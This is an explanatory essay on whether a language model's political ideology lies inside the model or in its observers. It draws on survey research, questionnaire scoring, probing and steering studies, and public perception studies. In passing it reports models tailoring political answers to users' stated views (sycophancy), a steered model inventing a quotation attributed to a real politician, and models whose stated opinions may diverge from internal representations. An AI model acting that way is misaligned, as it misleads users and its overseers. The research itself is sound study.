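# Is an AI model's ideology a property of the model or an attribution by its observers?

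## What it means to call a language model left-wing or right-wing

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. People often call these models left-wing, right-wing or "woke", but it is not clear what such labels describe. An ideology label is a word or score that places a model on a political scale, and an observer is anyone who assigns one, such as a user, a survey respondent, a researcher or an official.

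The sentence "this model leans left" can mean three things. It can mean that people who read the model's answers perceive a left-wing slant in them. It can mean that the answers, taken together, follow a left-wing pattern, whoever reads them. Or it can mean that something inside the model causes its answers to lean left. Most people expect all three to be true together, and perhaps they usually are. Three imaginary cases show how each can be true without the others.

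Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a joke about a left-wing politician. The company has put a crude word filter in front of the model, and the filter's list happens to contain the politician's surname. Users share screenshots of the refusal, and thousands conclude that the model leans left. The model now has a perceived slant, but its answers to several hundred policy questions favour neither side, and nothing inside it biases them towards one.

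Suppose a newspaper runs a chatbot under a hidden instruction that lists a left-wing party's position on forty issues. The model copies from the list in dry prose, and each reader sees only one or two answers, so nobody notices a lean. The answers do follow a left-wing pattern, but it comes from the list and disappears when the newspaper deletes the list.

Finally, suppose a developer trains a model on left-wing pamphlets, then trains it to decline every political question. Readers see no lean, and there are no political answers to check for a pattern. But the earlier training has left something in the model that would push its answers left if someone undid the later training.

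Researchers who test models for bias often don't say which claim they are testing. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, complain that earlier work rarely defined ideology. They choose the claim about answers, defining a model's ideology as a fairly stable pattern in the positions it expresses, and take no view on beliefs or mental states. They defend this choice by pointing out that political scientists place legislators on a scale by their recorded votes, without examining what they privately think.

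### Ideology in people

The difficulty predates language models. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, thought the word "ideology" too muddled by use and wrote mostly of belief systems, sets of ideas and attitudes held together by some form of constraint. Constraint here means how well an observer who knows one of a person's opinions can predict the others. For example, an observer told that an American opposes expanding Social Security will guess that he also opposes federal aid to education, steeply progressive income tax and the nationalisation of industry. The more often such guesses are right across a population, the more constraint its opinions show. Converse also described a dynamic form of constraint, in which changing one opinion obliges a person to adjust others.

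Logic explains little of why certain political opinions go together. Nobody can coherently want higher spending, lower revenue and a better-balanced budget, but few political opinions exclude each other so strictly. According to Converse, a very small number of people put the combinations together, and everyone else learns which opinions go together but only sometimes why.

He found that most citizens had received little of the package. In interviews from 1956, about 2½ per cent of a national US sample judged parties and candidates by an abstract yardstick such as the liberal–conservative scale, and another 9 per cent mentioned one without relying on it much. He also measured how well people's opinions on one issue predicted their opinions on another, using a coefficient that is zero when one gives no help in guessing the other. On similar questions in 1958, the coefficient averaged .53 between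 pairs of domestic issues among candidates for Congress and .23 among the general public. Opinions were also unstable. When interviewers asked the same people a typical policy question about two years apart, about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

One respondent called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood for the working man and he was a working man. He also felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. An observer who relied on his label would have guessed wrong about those views. Converse's remarks on the word "conservative" suggest that a label carries a lot of information only if the hearer knows which positions normally go together and they do go together in that case. Both conditions apply equally to a label on a language model.

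Measured constraint in the US public rose after the 1950s, but Rapoport (1978) describes a dispute over whether people had changed or only the survey questions had. Coppock and Green (2022) found that even the opinions of political elites, which are consistent with one another at any one moment, lack dynamic constraint. They suggest that elites may keep their opinions in line because others chide them for inconsistency. If that is right, social pressure accounts for much of the coherence in people's opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that a language model has no party friends and no reputation to protect, so any coherence in its answers must come from its training text, the structure of the network, or later training that rewards reasonable-sounding replies.

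The Socialist also illustrates the distinction political scientists draw between symbolic ideology, which a person professes, and operational ideology, which his policy answers imply. In the United States more people call themselves conservative than liberal, yet majorities take the liberal side on most policy questions. Free and Cantril first noticed this mismatch in 1967, and Ellis and Stimson later wrote a book about it. *Ideological Labels in America* (Claassen, Tucker and Smith, 2015) classified over 30 per cent of Americans as conservative by label but liberal on policy, and 20 per cent as the reverse. Ellis and Stimson attribute part of the mismatch to some people associating the word "conservative" with religion and traditional values, which they like, and giving little thought to government programmes. Symbolic and operational ideology are still closely related. In the US data of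 *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), people's self-placement accounts for over 61 per cent of the variance in the ideology computed from their policy answers.

The distinction also applies to models. An observer can ask a model to name its politics, or ask it about rent control and abortion and infer its politics from the answers. A model trained to say it has no political views may still take a side on rent control.

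### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, which developers set in two broad stages. In pretraining, they gradually adjust the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word in text from books, websites, social media and news reports. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses. Often they pay annotators to mark replies as good or bad, then adjust the numbers again to make replies like the approved ones more likely. Developers increasingly seek gains in capability from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

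Pretraining and training on human feedback may push a model in different political directions. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) describes a comparison of nine GPT-3.5-era models with US opinion polls. Models with pretraining alone tended towards the views of less educated, poorer or more conservative Americans, while those also trained on human feedback tended towards the views of more liberal, more educated and richer ones. Developers have long since replaced these models, and their successors may lean differently. But if one round of training can change a model's lean that much, a political label applies to a particular version of a model rather than to a whole brand.

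Even one version, with its numbers fixed, can answer the same question in different ways, partly by chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word), and the software then draws one in a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely word. Aldahoul and colleagues set it to zero for the 43 models they tested. They note that this does not guarantee identical replies, but the typical model's answers were almost perfectly consistent across their repeated trials.

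Text that comes before the question can also affect a model's answer. Companies usually place a system prompt there, a standing instruction that the user does not see. One system prompt in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) tells the model that it has "a strong and unwavering political ideology". Subtler context can shift answers too. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models short descriptions of imaginary people to impersonate and had them respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. Personas with a history theme tended to land to the left of the average position, and the larger models shifted further. Some of the descriptions may have contained political cues, in which case the models were partly following those cues.

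The side a model appears to take can also depend on how a question is worded. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Among the seven open-weight models (those whose parameters the developer publishes), which included Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B, the change of terms reversed the side the answer favoured in 16.9 per cent of pairs. The figure for the three closed models was 4.2 per cent, but they varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna's answers reversed in 20.9 per cent of pairs, while those of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9 per cent.

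The same team also found that the models gave more liberal answers to users who said they were liberal than to users who said they were conservative. The gap on a five-point scale ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what it infers the user wants to hear.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues conclude that political stance is not a fixed property of a model, which is a little too strong. As they acknowledge, the paired terms are not exact synonyms, so some of the movement may be a reasonable response to a different question. A model can also have a political leaning that shifts under pressure, as people do. Their results do rule out saying "this model leans left" without specifying who asked, in what words and under which system prompt. Aldahoul and colleagues reach much the same position, describing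 a family of response patterns, one for each role and set of instructions, instead of a single ideology.

### From answers to a score

Most claims about the politics of particular models rest on a questionnaire score, which researchers compute from a model's answers to a fixed set of political questions. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical item from a US election survey, which asks whether to use the military against illegal border crossings and offers five options from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Researchers convert each answer to a number. Agreement is left-wing for some statements and right-wing for others, so they reverse the sign for one group before averaging.

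Here is a toy version with three statements and two imaginary models. Strong agreement scores 2, agreement 1, a neutral answer 0, disagreement −1 and strong disagreement −2. Agreement with the first statement is the left-wing answer, so the sign of its score is reversed to make negative totals mean left.

| Statement | Model A | Points | Model B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes on high incomes (sign reversed) | strongly agree | −2 | agree | −1 |
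| Use the army to stop illegal border crossings | strongly disagree | −2 | disagree | −1 |
| Leave health insurance to private companies | strongly agree | +2 | neutral | 0 |
| Average | | −0.67 | | −0.67 |

Both models score as mildly left-wing, and their scores match to two decimal places. Model B is in fact mildly left-wing, but Model A holds two strong left-wing positions and one strong right-wing position. Anyone who used Model A's score to guess its view of health insurance would be badly wrong.

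Real models can resemble Model A. Aldahoul and colleagues report that moderate overall positions among their 43 models often hide strongly partisan positions that cancel out, so a model may be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Averages over people hide the same thing. In the toy example, the researcher has to decide which answer is left-wing, an arbitrary step that Aldahoul and colleagues avoid. They asked the models to vote on 1,221 bills that had come before Congress and placed each model near the legislators who voted most like it.

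Researchers must also decide how to score the answers and how to handle refusals. Peng and colleagues tested a different set of 43 models, released between April 2023 and September 2024 and including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Their score combines the direction of a model's answers with their consistency, and it placed most of the models on the left or centre-left. Refusals complicate any method. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues included a description of the user with each question, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 per cent of the questions, and it failed more often when the description was of a conservative. They excluded the model from that analysis. Averaging only the usable answers would have based its score on a sample that underrepresented conservative users.

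It is also unclear whether tests designed for people measure anything similar in a machine. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) urges great care in using such tests even on humans, and more care with systems that imitate human writing.

### Treating a machine as an agent

A score summarises answers that a model has already given, but people who call a model left-wing usually also have expectations about its next answer. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes this kind of prediction using a chess computer. Its opponent could in principle predict the next move from the physical state of the circuits (the physical stance) or from the program, assuming it runs as designed (the design stance). In practice, neither method is feasible with a good chess computer. The opponent does better to ask which move would be most rational, given the aim of winning, the rules and the information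 the machine has about the board. This is the intentional stance, which involves predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's definition of an intentional system requires only that such predictions work, and leaves open whether the computer really has beliefs. The choice of stance is practical, and a repairman would sensibly choose a different one. An observer who reasons that a model "cares about equality" and will therefore support rent control is taking the intentional stance towards the model.

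### Four views of the label

Suppose that predictions based on calling a model left-wing or right-wing mostly come true. Trait realists explain this by saying that one underlying variable inside the model causes its answers, and that this variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. A rival view treats political lean as a response-dependent property, as some philosophers take colour to be. On this view, a model leans left if suitable readers, under suitable conditions, see it as leaning left. Interpretivists hold that having an attitude consists in being well predicted, or best interpreted, as having it. A reliable enough pattern in what the model does is therefore already its ideology, whether or not the pattern has a separate inner cause. Instrumentalists make the weakest claim, that people may use the label where it helps without claiming that anything corresponds to it. A harsher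 critic would add that the label misleads more than it helps and that people should drop it.

Evidence can help resolve some of the disagreement. If readers' judgements differ from questionnaire scores, or from one another, then perceived slant is distinct from the pattern in the answers, and anyone who calls a model left-wing or right-wing has to choose which they mean. If a score fails to predict how the same model handles a new question, an essay or a practical task, interpretivists have no general pattern to point to, and instrumentalists can't defend the label as useful. To support trait realism, researchers would also have to find something inside the model that, when altered, shifts its answers on many issues together. No experiment can settle whether successful prediction without such a cause would be enough for a model to have an ideology.

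## The view that ideology is a state or trait inside the model

On one view, a political label describes something inside a model that makes its answers lean left or right. If a model's answers on many issues go together, trait realists infer that one hidden variable causes them all, as psychologists infer an ability from test scores. Other supporters of this view look inside the network for numbers that track political position, then change those numbers and see whether the model's text changes too.

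### One hidden cause behind many answers

Trait realists think ideology is a property of a model that causes its opinions, rather than a summary of them, just as temperature is a property of the air that causes thermometer readings. The readings of a mercury thermometer and a digital one on the same wall rise and fall together because the air's temperature affects both, and that temperature would still be there if someone took the thermometers away. Similarly, if models that favour higher taxes also tend to favour stricter gun laws and easier access to abortion, and logic doesn't connect these opinions, a shared cause is the natural explanation.

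Psychologists call a variable latent when they infer it from people's answers instead of observing it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the usual statistical models of such variables make sense only if one takes the variable to be real. In these models, a person's position on the latent variable determines how likely each answer is, so the variable has to exist before anyone asks the questions. Socioeconomic status is different because researchers compute it from income, education and occupation, so a pay rise improves a person's status rather than resulting from it. If ideology is like socioeconomic status, an ideology score can summarise an AI model's answers but can't explain them.

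Realism also has a testable consequence. If one variable causes all the answers, then among models with the same position on that variable, knowing one answer should not help predict another. If it does help, something else connects those answers.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* applies a latent-variable method called item response theory to language models. The method gives each respondent a position θ on the hidden variable. It gives each question two numbers: b, the position at which a respondent is equally likely to give either answer, and a, which sets how sharply the question separates respondents on either side of b. For a question with two possible answers, the probability of one of them is

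1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A respondent one unit above b gives that answer 73 per cent of the time if a is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if a is 3. Questions with a higher a therefore count for more than they would in a simple average, which weights every question equally.

The researchers wrote 105 statements about US social and economic policy. They trained a left-wing and a right-wing version of both ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct. The two original models and the four trained versions each gave 105 free-text replies to every statement. Another model, Mistral-Small 24B, classified each reply as one of four grades of agreement or as a refusal to take sides. The researchers then fitted one variable to the refusals and another to the direction of the remaining answers.

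The original ChatGPT refused to take sides 92.55 per cent of the time and the original Llama 55.02 per cent, while the four retrained versions refused between 0.42 and 12.56 per cent of the time. When the original models did take sides, each scored between its left-wing and right-wing versions. The researchers conclude that ready-made models are less ideological than earlier studies claimed.

Their result supports trait realism less than it might seem to. The researchers created the left-wing and right-wing models by training them on text that was consistently liberal or conservative across many topics, so it is unsurprising that one variable separates them. The 630 replies to each statement came from only six models. ChatGPT took sides so rarely that its position depends on about eight of the 105 statements in each run. The researchers call the work a pilot study and note that their scale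 measures bias relative to the models they trained.

Borsboom and his co-authors argue that a variable that explains how people differ from one another need not correspond to anything that operates inside each person. Similarly, a score that separates 43 models describes differences between them, but doesn't show that any one of them contains a single setting that controls its answers. To show that, researchers have to look inside one model and change something.

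### Finding a political direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. For every word, each head produces a list of numbers called its activation. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that researchers train to estimate some quantity from these numbers, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results.

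Suppose a head produces only two numbers: (1, 4) when the model writes as a very liberal senator, (2, 3) when it writes as a moderate, and (4, 1) when it writes as a very conservative one. Subtracting the second number from the first gives −3, −1 and 3, which orders the senators from most liberal to most conservative. This subtraction gives the two numbers weights of 1 and −1, and those weights define a direction in the space of possible activations that runs from liberal to conservative. Real heads produce many more numbers, but the principle is the same.

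In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for such directions in three models from 2023: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. For each of the 552 members of the 116th Congress, a count that includes the president, they asked each model for a statement by that politician, began its reply with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the activation of every attention head.

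Kim and colleagues then trained a separate probe on each head (1,024 probes for Llama), using half the lawmakers for training and the other half for testing. Each probe predicted a lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). If y is a lawmaker's score, x the head's activation and w the probe's weights, training chose the w that minimised the sum of (y − w·x)² over the lawmakers in the training half, plus a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

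The researchers measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the probe puts lawmakers in exactly the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the right one. The best single head reached .854 in Llama, .846 in Mistral and .861 in Vicuna. Averaging the 32 best heads raised these to .870, .864 and .885. More complex probes, which can detect curved patterns, did about as well. When the researchers shuffled the scores among lawmakers, the correlation fell to about .15, so the probes could not have fitted just any set of labels.

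These correlations are less impressive than they look because Congress divides so sharply by party. In an evenly split Congress whose parties' scores don't overlap, a probe that gave all Democrats one score and all Republicans another would reach about .87. A probe that separated the parties but ordered members at random within each would reach .75. The real probes probably picked up some differences within the parties, but most of their success could come from distinguishing Democrats from Republicans. The lawmakers' scores may also have been in the models' training data.

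A test on news outlets resolves much of this worry, because the outlets aren't members of Congress. Kim and colleagues asked the models for statements from 400 US outlets and applied the probes they had trained on politicians, without retraining them. They compared the results with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, which has panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts judge individual articles. The correlations were .798 for Llama, .764 for Mistral and .720 for Vicuna.

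### Pushing the model along the direction

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Researchers therefore test whether a direction affects the text by adding it to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. Kim and colleagues replaced each chosen head's activation x with x + ασw, where w is the probe's weights, σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary, and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes towards conservative text and a negative one towards liberal text.

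The three models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues at different steering strengths (α). GPT-4o rated the essays' slant on a seven-point scale; its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of a politically mixed group of ten people. When at least 64 attention heads were steered, the correlation between α and the rated slant was .607 for Llama, .396 for Mistral and .381 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and only weakly on free speech and trust in science. Steering the later layers had almost no effect, and strengths above 30 tended to make the text incoherent.

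Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied a somewhat newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and used politicians' words instead of their names. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and trained a probe at each of its 32 layers to predict the author's party. Probes at the earliest layers did little better than chance. At layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet further right than a random Democratic one about 93.5 per cent of the time in cross-validation. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, its answer was correct 64.4 per cent of the time. She takes the gap as evidence that the model encodes more about party than its answers show, though the two percentages measure different things, and only the probe was trained on labelled tweets.

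Tam then steered the model along this direction on 150 prompts. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for fair and universal coverage. When steered right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed the phrase to a real Republican congressman, in a quotation Tam could not trace. Steering also changed which American cities the model recommended moving to, but not which car it recommended buying.

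Steering did not always have the intended effect in Tam's examples. When steered to the right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare, and it defended the legality of adding judges to the Supreme Court. Tam gives examples without counting how often steering worked, so her study shows that the direction can change the model's political text, but not how reliably it does so.

Looking for a single direction may also be a mistake. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write left-wing and right-wing statements about 970 news headlines, sorted into economic, diplomatic, civil and social topics. They trained probes for each topic on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen3 families. At the best layer, the probes distinguished left-wing from right-wing statements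 with an average accuracy of 92 to 96 per cent, depending on the model.

In the early layers of Llama3-8B, the directions for different areas overlapped in odd ways. At layer 8, the directions for economic equality, a left-wing idea, and civil authority, a right-wing one, were nearly the same, with a similarity of .85, where 1 means identical. By layer 28 their similarity had fallen to −.17, and the directions for different areas were largely unrelated. Probes for separate areas also generalized better to statements from new sources than a probe trained on one left–right axis.

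This makes it harder for a trait realist to claim that one variable controls everything. If a model represents left-wing economics separately from left-wing social policy, it could lean left on one and right on the other, as many of the models tested by Aldahoul and colleagues did. But separate directions don't rule out a general lean, because a model could lean left in all four areas. Hu and colleagues also chose the four areas to avoid overlap and treated weak similarity between them as a sign of success, so their method favours finding separate directions.

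### Representing an ideology and holding one

A language model that can write as any senator must represent differences between senators' politics, but this doesn't show that it has politics of its own. Similarly, a novelist who can write convincing speeches for senators of both parties must know what each senator would say. A brain scan might find activity that tracks how conservative each senator is, and stimulating that part of her brain might make her speeches more conservative, but none of this would reveal how she votes. The objection applies directly to the directions Kim and colleagues found, because they trained their probes while the models were impersonating people. Their main claim is only that models represent political perspectives and that researchers can use the representation to steer text.

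In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts, such as tax, from propositions, such as "taxes on the rich should rise", and propositions from attitudes towards them, such as believing, wanting or supposing. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, they still don't know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If they know which proposition it represents, they still don't know whether the system has it as a goal, expects it to happen or is considering it for the sake of argument.

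Political probes mostly find something like a concept of how left-wing or right-wing the current text or speaker is. When a model writes as Elizabeth Warren, its activations carry information about her politics, but the attitude this most resembles is supposition, because the model is predicting what would come next if Warren were speaking.

Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which persist while inactive, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network's activations would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights (the numbers learned in training) would encode dispositional ones. People who call a model left-wing usually mean something lasting, which would have to be in the weights. Steering changes only the activations, and its effect ends when the researcher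 stops adding the direction.

This view doesn't require a model to have a mind. Chalmers allows for "generalized propositional attitudes", which even a thermostat could have, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. A model could have an ideology in this thin sense if it had an inner state that represented a political goal or standard and guided its output.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) require a system to have both internal representations and stable dispositions to act on them before they would credit it with beliefs and desires. They argue that language models meet the first condition on all the leading philosophical theories of representation, but they find the evidence on the second inconclusive. Similarly, the political studies show convincingly that models represent ideology, but they provide much less evidence about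 whether models are disposed to act on one.

Researchers would need evidence of three further things to show that a model holds an ideology. The model should have a default position on one side of the political direction when nobody has asked it to play a role. That position should cause its lean across many kinds of task, and it should persist when the language, the wording or the assigned role changes.

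### Whether the model has a default position

In the study by Kim and colleagues, the unsteered essays (α = 0) from all three models averaged on the liberal side of the midpoint. But the researchers had begun each reply with the words "Regarding [issue], I believe that", which pressed the model to take a side. They also examined the probes' readings on many policy issues, and those for Mistral may have leaned conservative. If so, the model's position on the direction did not match the liberal lean of its unsteered essays.

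A second study of Llama 3.1 8B, Tam's *The Neutral Mask* (2026), found a clearer mismatch. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences, most of them political, to the Instruct version and to the base model, which has had only pretraining. She scored both on the direction she had found earlier, where positive numbers mean Republican. The Instruct model's scores averaged 0.169 and were almost all positive, which at face value would make the model right-wing. But its replies to the political prompts were balanced, usually setting out the arguments on each side.

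To find out why, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. About 68 per cent of the average score was a constant that the autoencoder had learned from the congressional tweets. Most of the contribution from active features came from one that responded to formal, numbered, source-citing prose. Republicans had used this format more in the tweets, so a model that tended to write numbered lists scored as slightly Republican. The five features that Tam had linked to recognisable partisan content, such as attacks on Biden or progressive advocacy, were inactive on all 84 prompts.

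She says the constant of 0.114 reflects where congressional tweets fall on the scale, but the party averages she reports are −0.086 and 0.080, so the average tweet should score below 0.114. Even so, the study shows that zero on a probe is not the political centre. Researchers who want to locate a model's default position first have to show what a neutral text of the same length and style would score.

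The base model took no consistent side. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but it called Medicare for All a disaster for the American people. Asked what the Heritage Foundation promotes, it answered in the conservative think tank's own voice, and it spoke for the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". It seemed to continue each sentence in the voice of someone likely to have written it. Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan positions, because she trained the probe on the Instruct version, but the completions are easy to interpret without the probe.

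### Whether the direction causes the lean

Steering shows that adding a political direction can produce a lean, but not that the direction causes the lean a model already has. To test that, researchers have to ablate, or remove, the direction and see whether the lean disappears.

Tam tried this in *The Amplifying Mirror*. Without its partisan component, the model described Bernie Sanders in plain biographical terms, but it still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative complaint about doctors losing their independence, and it kept a left-leaning tone on repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, that partisanship may take up several directions, or that later layers may rebuild what she removed. If the lean is spread throughout the weights, the model lacks the single political variable that trait realists describe. Under the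 other two explanations, the model could still have such a variable, but a single probe couldn't fully capture it.

There is good evidence that adding a political direction affects more than one kind of output. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, derived directions for Llama-3.1-8B from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, then had the model take the Political Compass questionnaire. Steering a quarter of its attention heads moved the average score the intended way under all 11 phrasings of the request. Kim and colleagues' results with essays and Tam's with sentence completions add to this evidence. But none of these studies tested the same direction in the same model on all three tasks, so they don't show that a single variable affects all of them.

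Later training can also weaken the connection between a direction and the text a model produces. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam steered both versions of Llama along five single features, and along the whole direction as a control. When she pushed along the anti-Biden feature, the base model's output called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the Instruct model's output described what the programmes aim to do. Tam concludes that training for neutrality cut the causal path from partisan features to text. That is too strong, because her other study had changed the same Instruct model's text by pushing along the whole direction. A safer conclusion is that the path still exists, but single policy features no longer have enough influence to change the answer.

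Hu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B toward right-wing views and asked it about raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor. In the middle layers, "negative" became a likely next word, but in the last two layers "subject" replaced it, as if the model were about to call the question subjective. They take this as a sign that a model's stated opinion can differ from its internal intention. But the model was suppressing an opinion that the researchers had supplied by steering it, so the experiment leaves open whether it had a hidden opinion of its own.

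### Whether the position persists

Gurgurov and colleagues provide the best evidence on persistence, but it is mixed. Steering Llama along directions they had found in English also shifted its questionnaire answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the model seems to represent political differences in a way that several languages share. However, at the strength they used for their main English result, steering the model left in Turkish raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62.

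The models' unsteered positions varied much more. Gurgurov and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse families in 14 languages and found significant differences between languages in every model. English usually produced some of the most left-wing and libertarian answers. Aya-Expanse-8B was near the centre in most languages but in the authoritarian-right quadrant in Turkish. Translation may explain part of this variation, since a translated statement can have a different political meaning. But if the answers reveal an inner position, that position depends on the language of the question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues showed that answers also shift with the politics of the person asking.

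Some researchers treat persistence as a matter of degree. Kabir and co-authors (2025) use the term "ideological depth" for how robust and complex a model's internal political representations are. They take resistance to steering as a sign of depth, so a model that readily switches sides has a shallow ideology. Resistance alone is a poor guide, as Tam's comparison of the two Llamas shows. The Instruct model kept giving both sides under pushes that moved the base model. A model trained to be neutral and a committed partisan could both resist steering, so researchers would also need to check what each one says without it.

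Tam's Llama also resembles the imaginary model trained on left-wing pamphlets and then trained to decline political questions. In both, later training hides partisan material from earlier training. But judging by Llama's base version, undoing its later training would not reveal a steady lean, because the model would again write as a progressive after some prompts and as a conservative after others.

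## The view that ideology is what readers perceive

Most people who call a chatbot left-wing have read some of its answers and noticed a slant, but haven't examined its internal workings. On the response-dependent view, the label describes only that slant, so whether it applies depends on how the answers would seem to suitable readers under suitable conditions.

The comparison with colour explains the word "suitable". On one account, a tomato is red because it would look red to people with normal sight in daylight. It is still red in a dark cupboard, or when a colour-blind shopper takes it for green. In the same way, an answer can lean left before anybody has read it, and many people can call a model left-wing and be wrong. In the imaginary case of the word filter, many users had seen little more than screenshots of a refusal. A defender of the view can say that these users judged under poor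 conditions and that the model never leaned left.

### The argument for the view

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, comes close to this view in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025). He writes that political bias is "in the eye of the beholder" and that on contested issues there is "no ground truth". Hall mainly wants to know how to measure bias and who should judge it, but his remarks suggest an argument about what bias is.

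The argument begins with questions that have no correct answer. People who agree on every fact about the death penalty may still disagree about keeping it, because they weigh mercy and retribution differently. A thermometer's error is the gap between its reading and the true temperature. If there is no true answer about the death penalty, researchers must measure a model's slant against something else.

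People also decide what "left" and "right" mean, and those meanings change. A post on the forum LessWrong, *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, points out that before Trump most Republicans proudly cited the evidence against tariffs. An article attacking tariffs might have seemed right-wing then, but some readers would call it left-wing now. The article hasn't changed, so the difference must come from the people who classify it.

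Finally, slant is often a matter of emphasis. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer from one of Alibaba's models, which said that the death penalty should be abolished because it denies people a second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder. No formula determines how much a missing argument counts. Readers weigh it against the rest of the text and form an impression, and a defender of the view will say that only such impressions could make one weighting correct.

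The argument is weaker at its start than at its end. An answer that calls for abolishing the death penalty takes a side, even if nobody can say whether the death penalty is right and even if no reader notices. The tariff example has a similar problem. People decide what the word "mammal" means, but whales were mammals even when most people thought they were fish. In the same way, an observer can find out whether attacking tariffs counts as right-wing by checking what right-wing parties currently say about them, without asking how anyone perceives the article.

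The view has better support when slant comes from what an answer emphasises or leaves out. Slant of this kind may be like humour. A comedian can explain why a joke works by pointing to its timing and surprise ending, but those features make it funny only because people tend to laugh at them. Similarly, an observer can point to the arguments an answer leaves out, but perhaps those omissions make the answer slanted only because readers tend to find it unfair.

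### Choosing the readers

People with normal sight agree about the colour of most things and gain nothing by misreporting it. Readers judging a model's politics often disagree, and many want a particular verdict, so the choice of readers may determine the result. For example, Americans will probably judge a model against American politics, so they might see an answer in favour of public health insurance as left-wing, while Swedes might find it ordinary.

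Defenders of this view could avoid choosing which readers count by giving each group its own label. A model might lean left for Republicans and be neutral for Democrats, just as a room can be warm for one person and cold for another. But a Republican who calls a chatbot biased and a Democrat who denies it think they disagree. If each is only describing how the answers seem to people in their own party, both are right and there is no disagreement. Most defenders will want to treat the disagreement as real, so they need a single group of readers whose judgment counts for everyone.

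### What 10,007 Americans saw

In 2025, Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford published a study in which the American public judged the slant of AI models. They objected that existing methods often treated slant as an objective property of a model, although slant might vary with the prompt, the reader, the timing and the context.

The researchers asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including gun control, school vouchers, tariffs and birthright citizenship. They added some questions that respondents said they would ask. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, respondents compared answers head to head without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer says in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the researchers asked respondents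 which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then asked for the direction of the bias. The 10,007 respondents made 18 assessments each, for a total of 180,126.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, although Republicans saw a stronger slant. Harrison reports that Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, where they saw the least. xAI's models came second, even though the company's owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI.

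Overall, the models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This is hard to reconcile with the party results, because Democrats saw a slant in the models of seven companies, which must include at least one of these two. The party counts may include slants too small to be statistically reliable.

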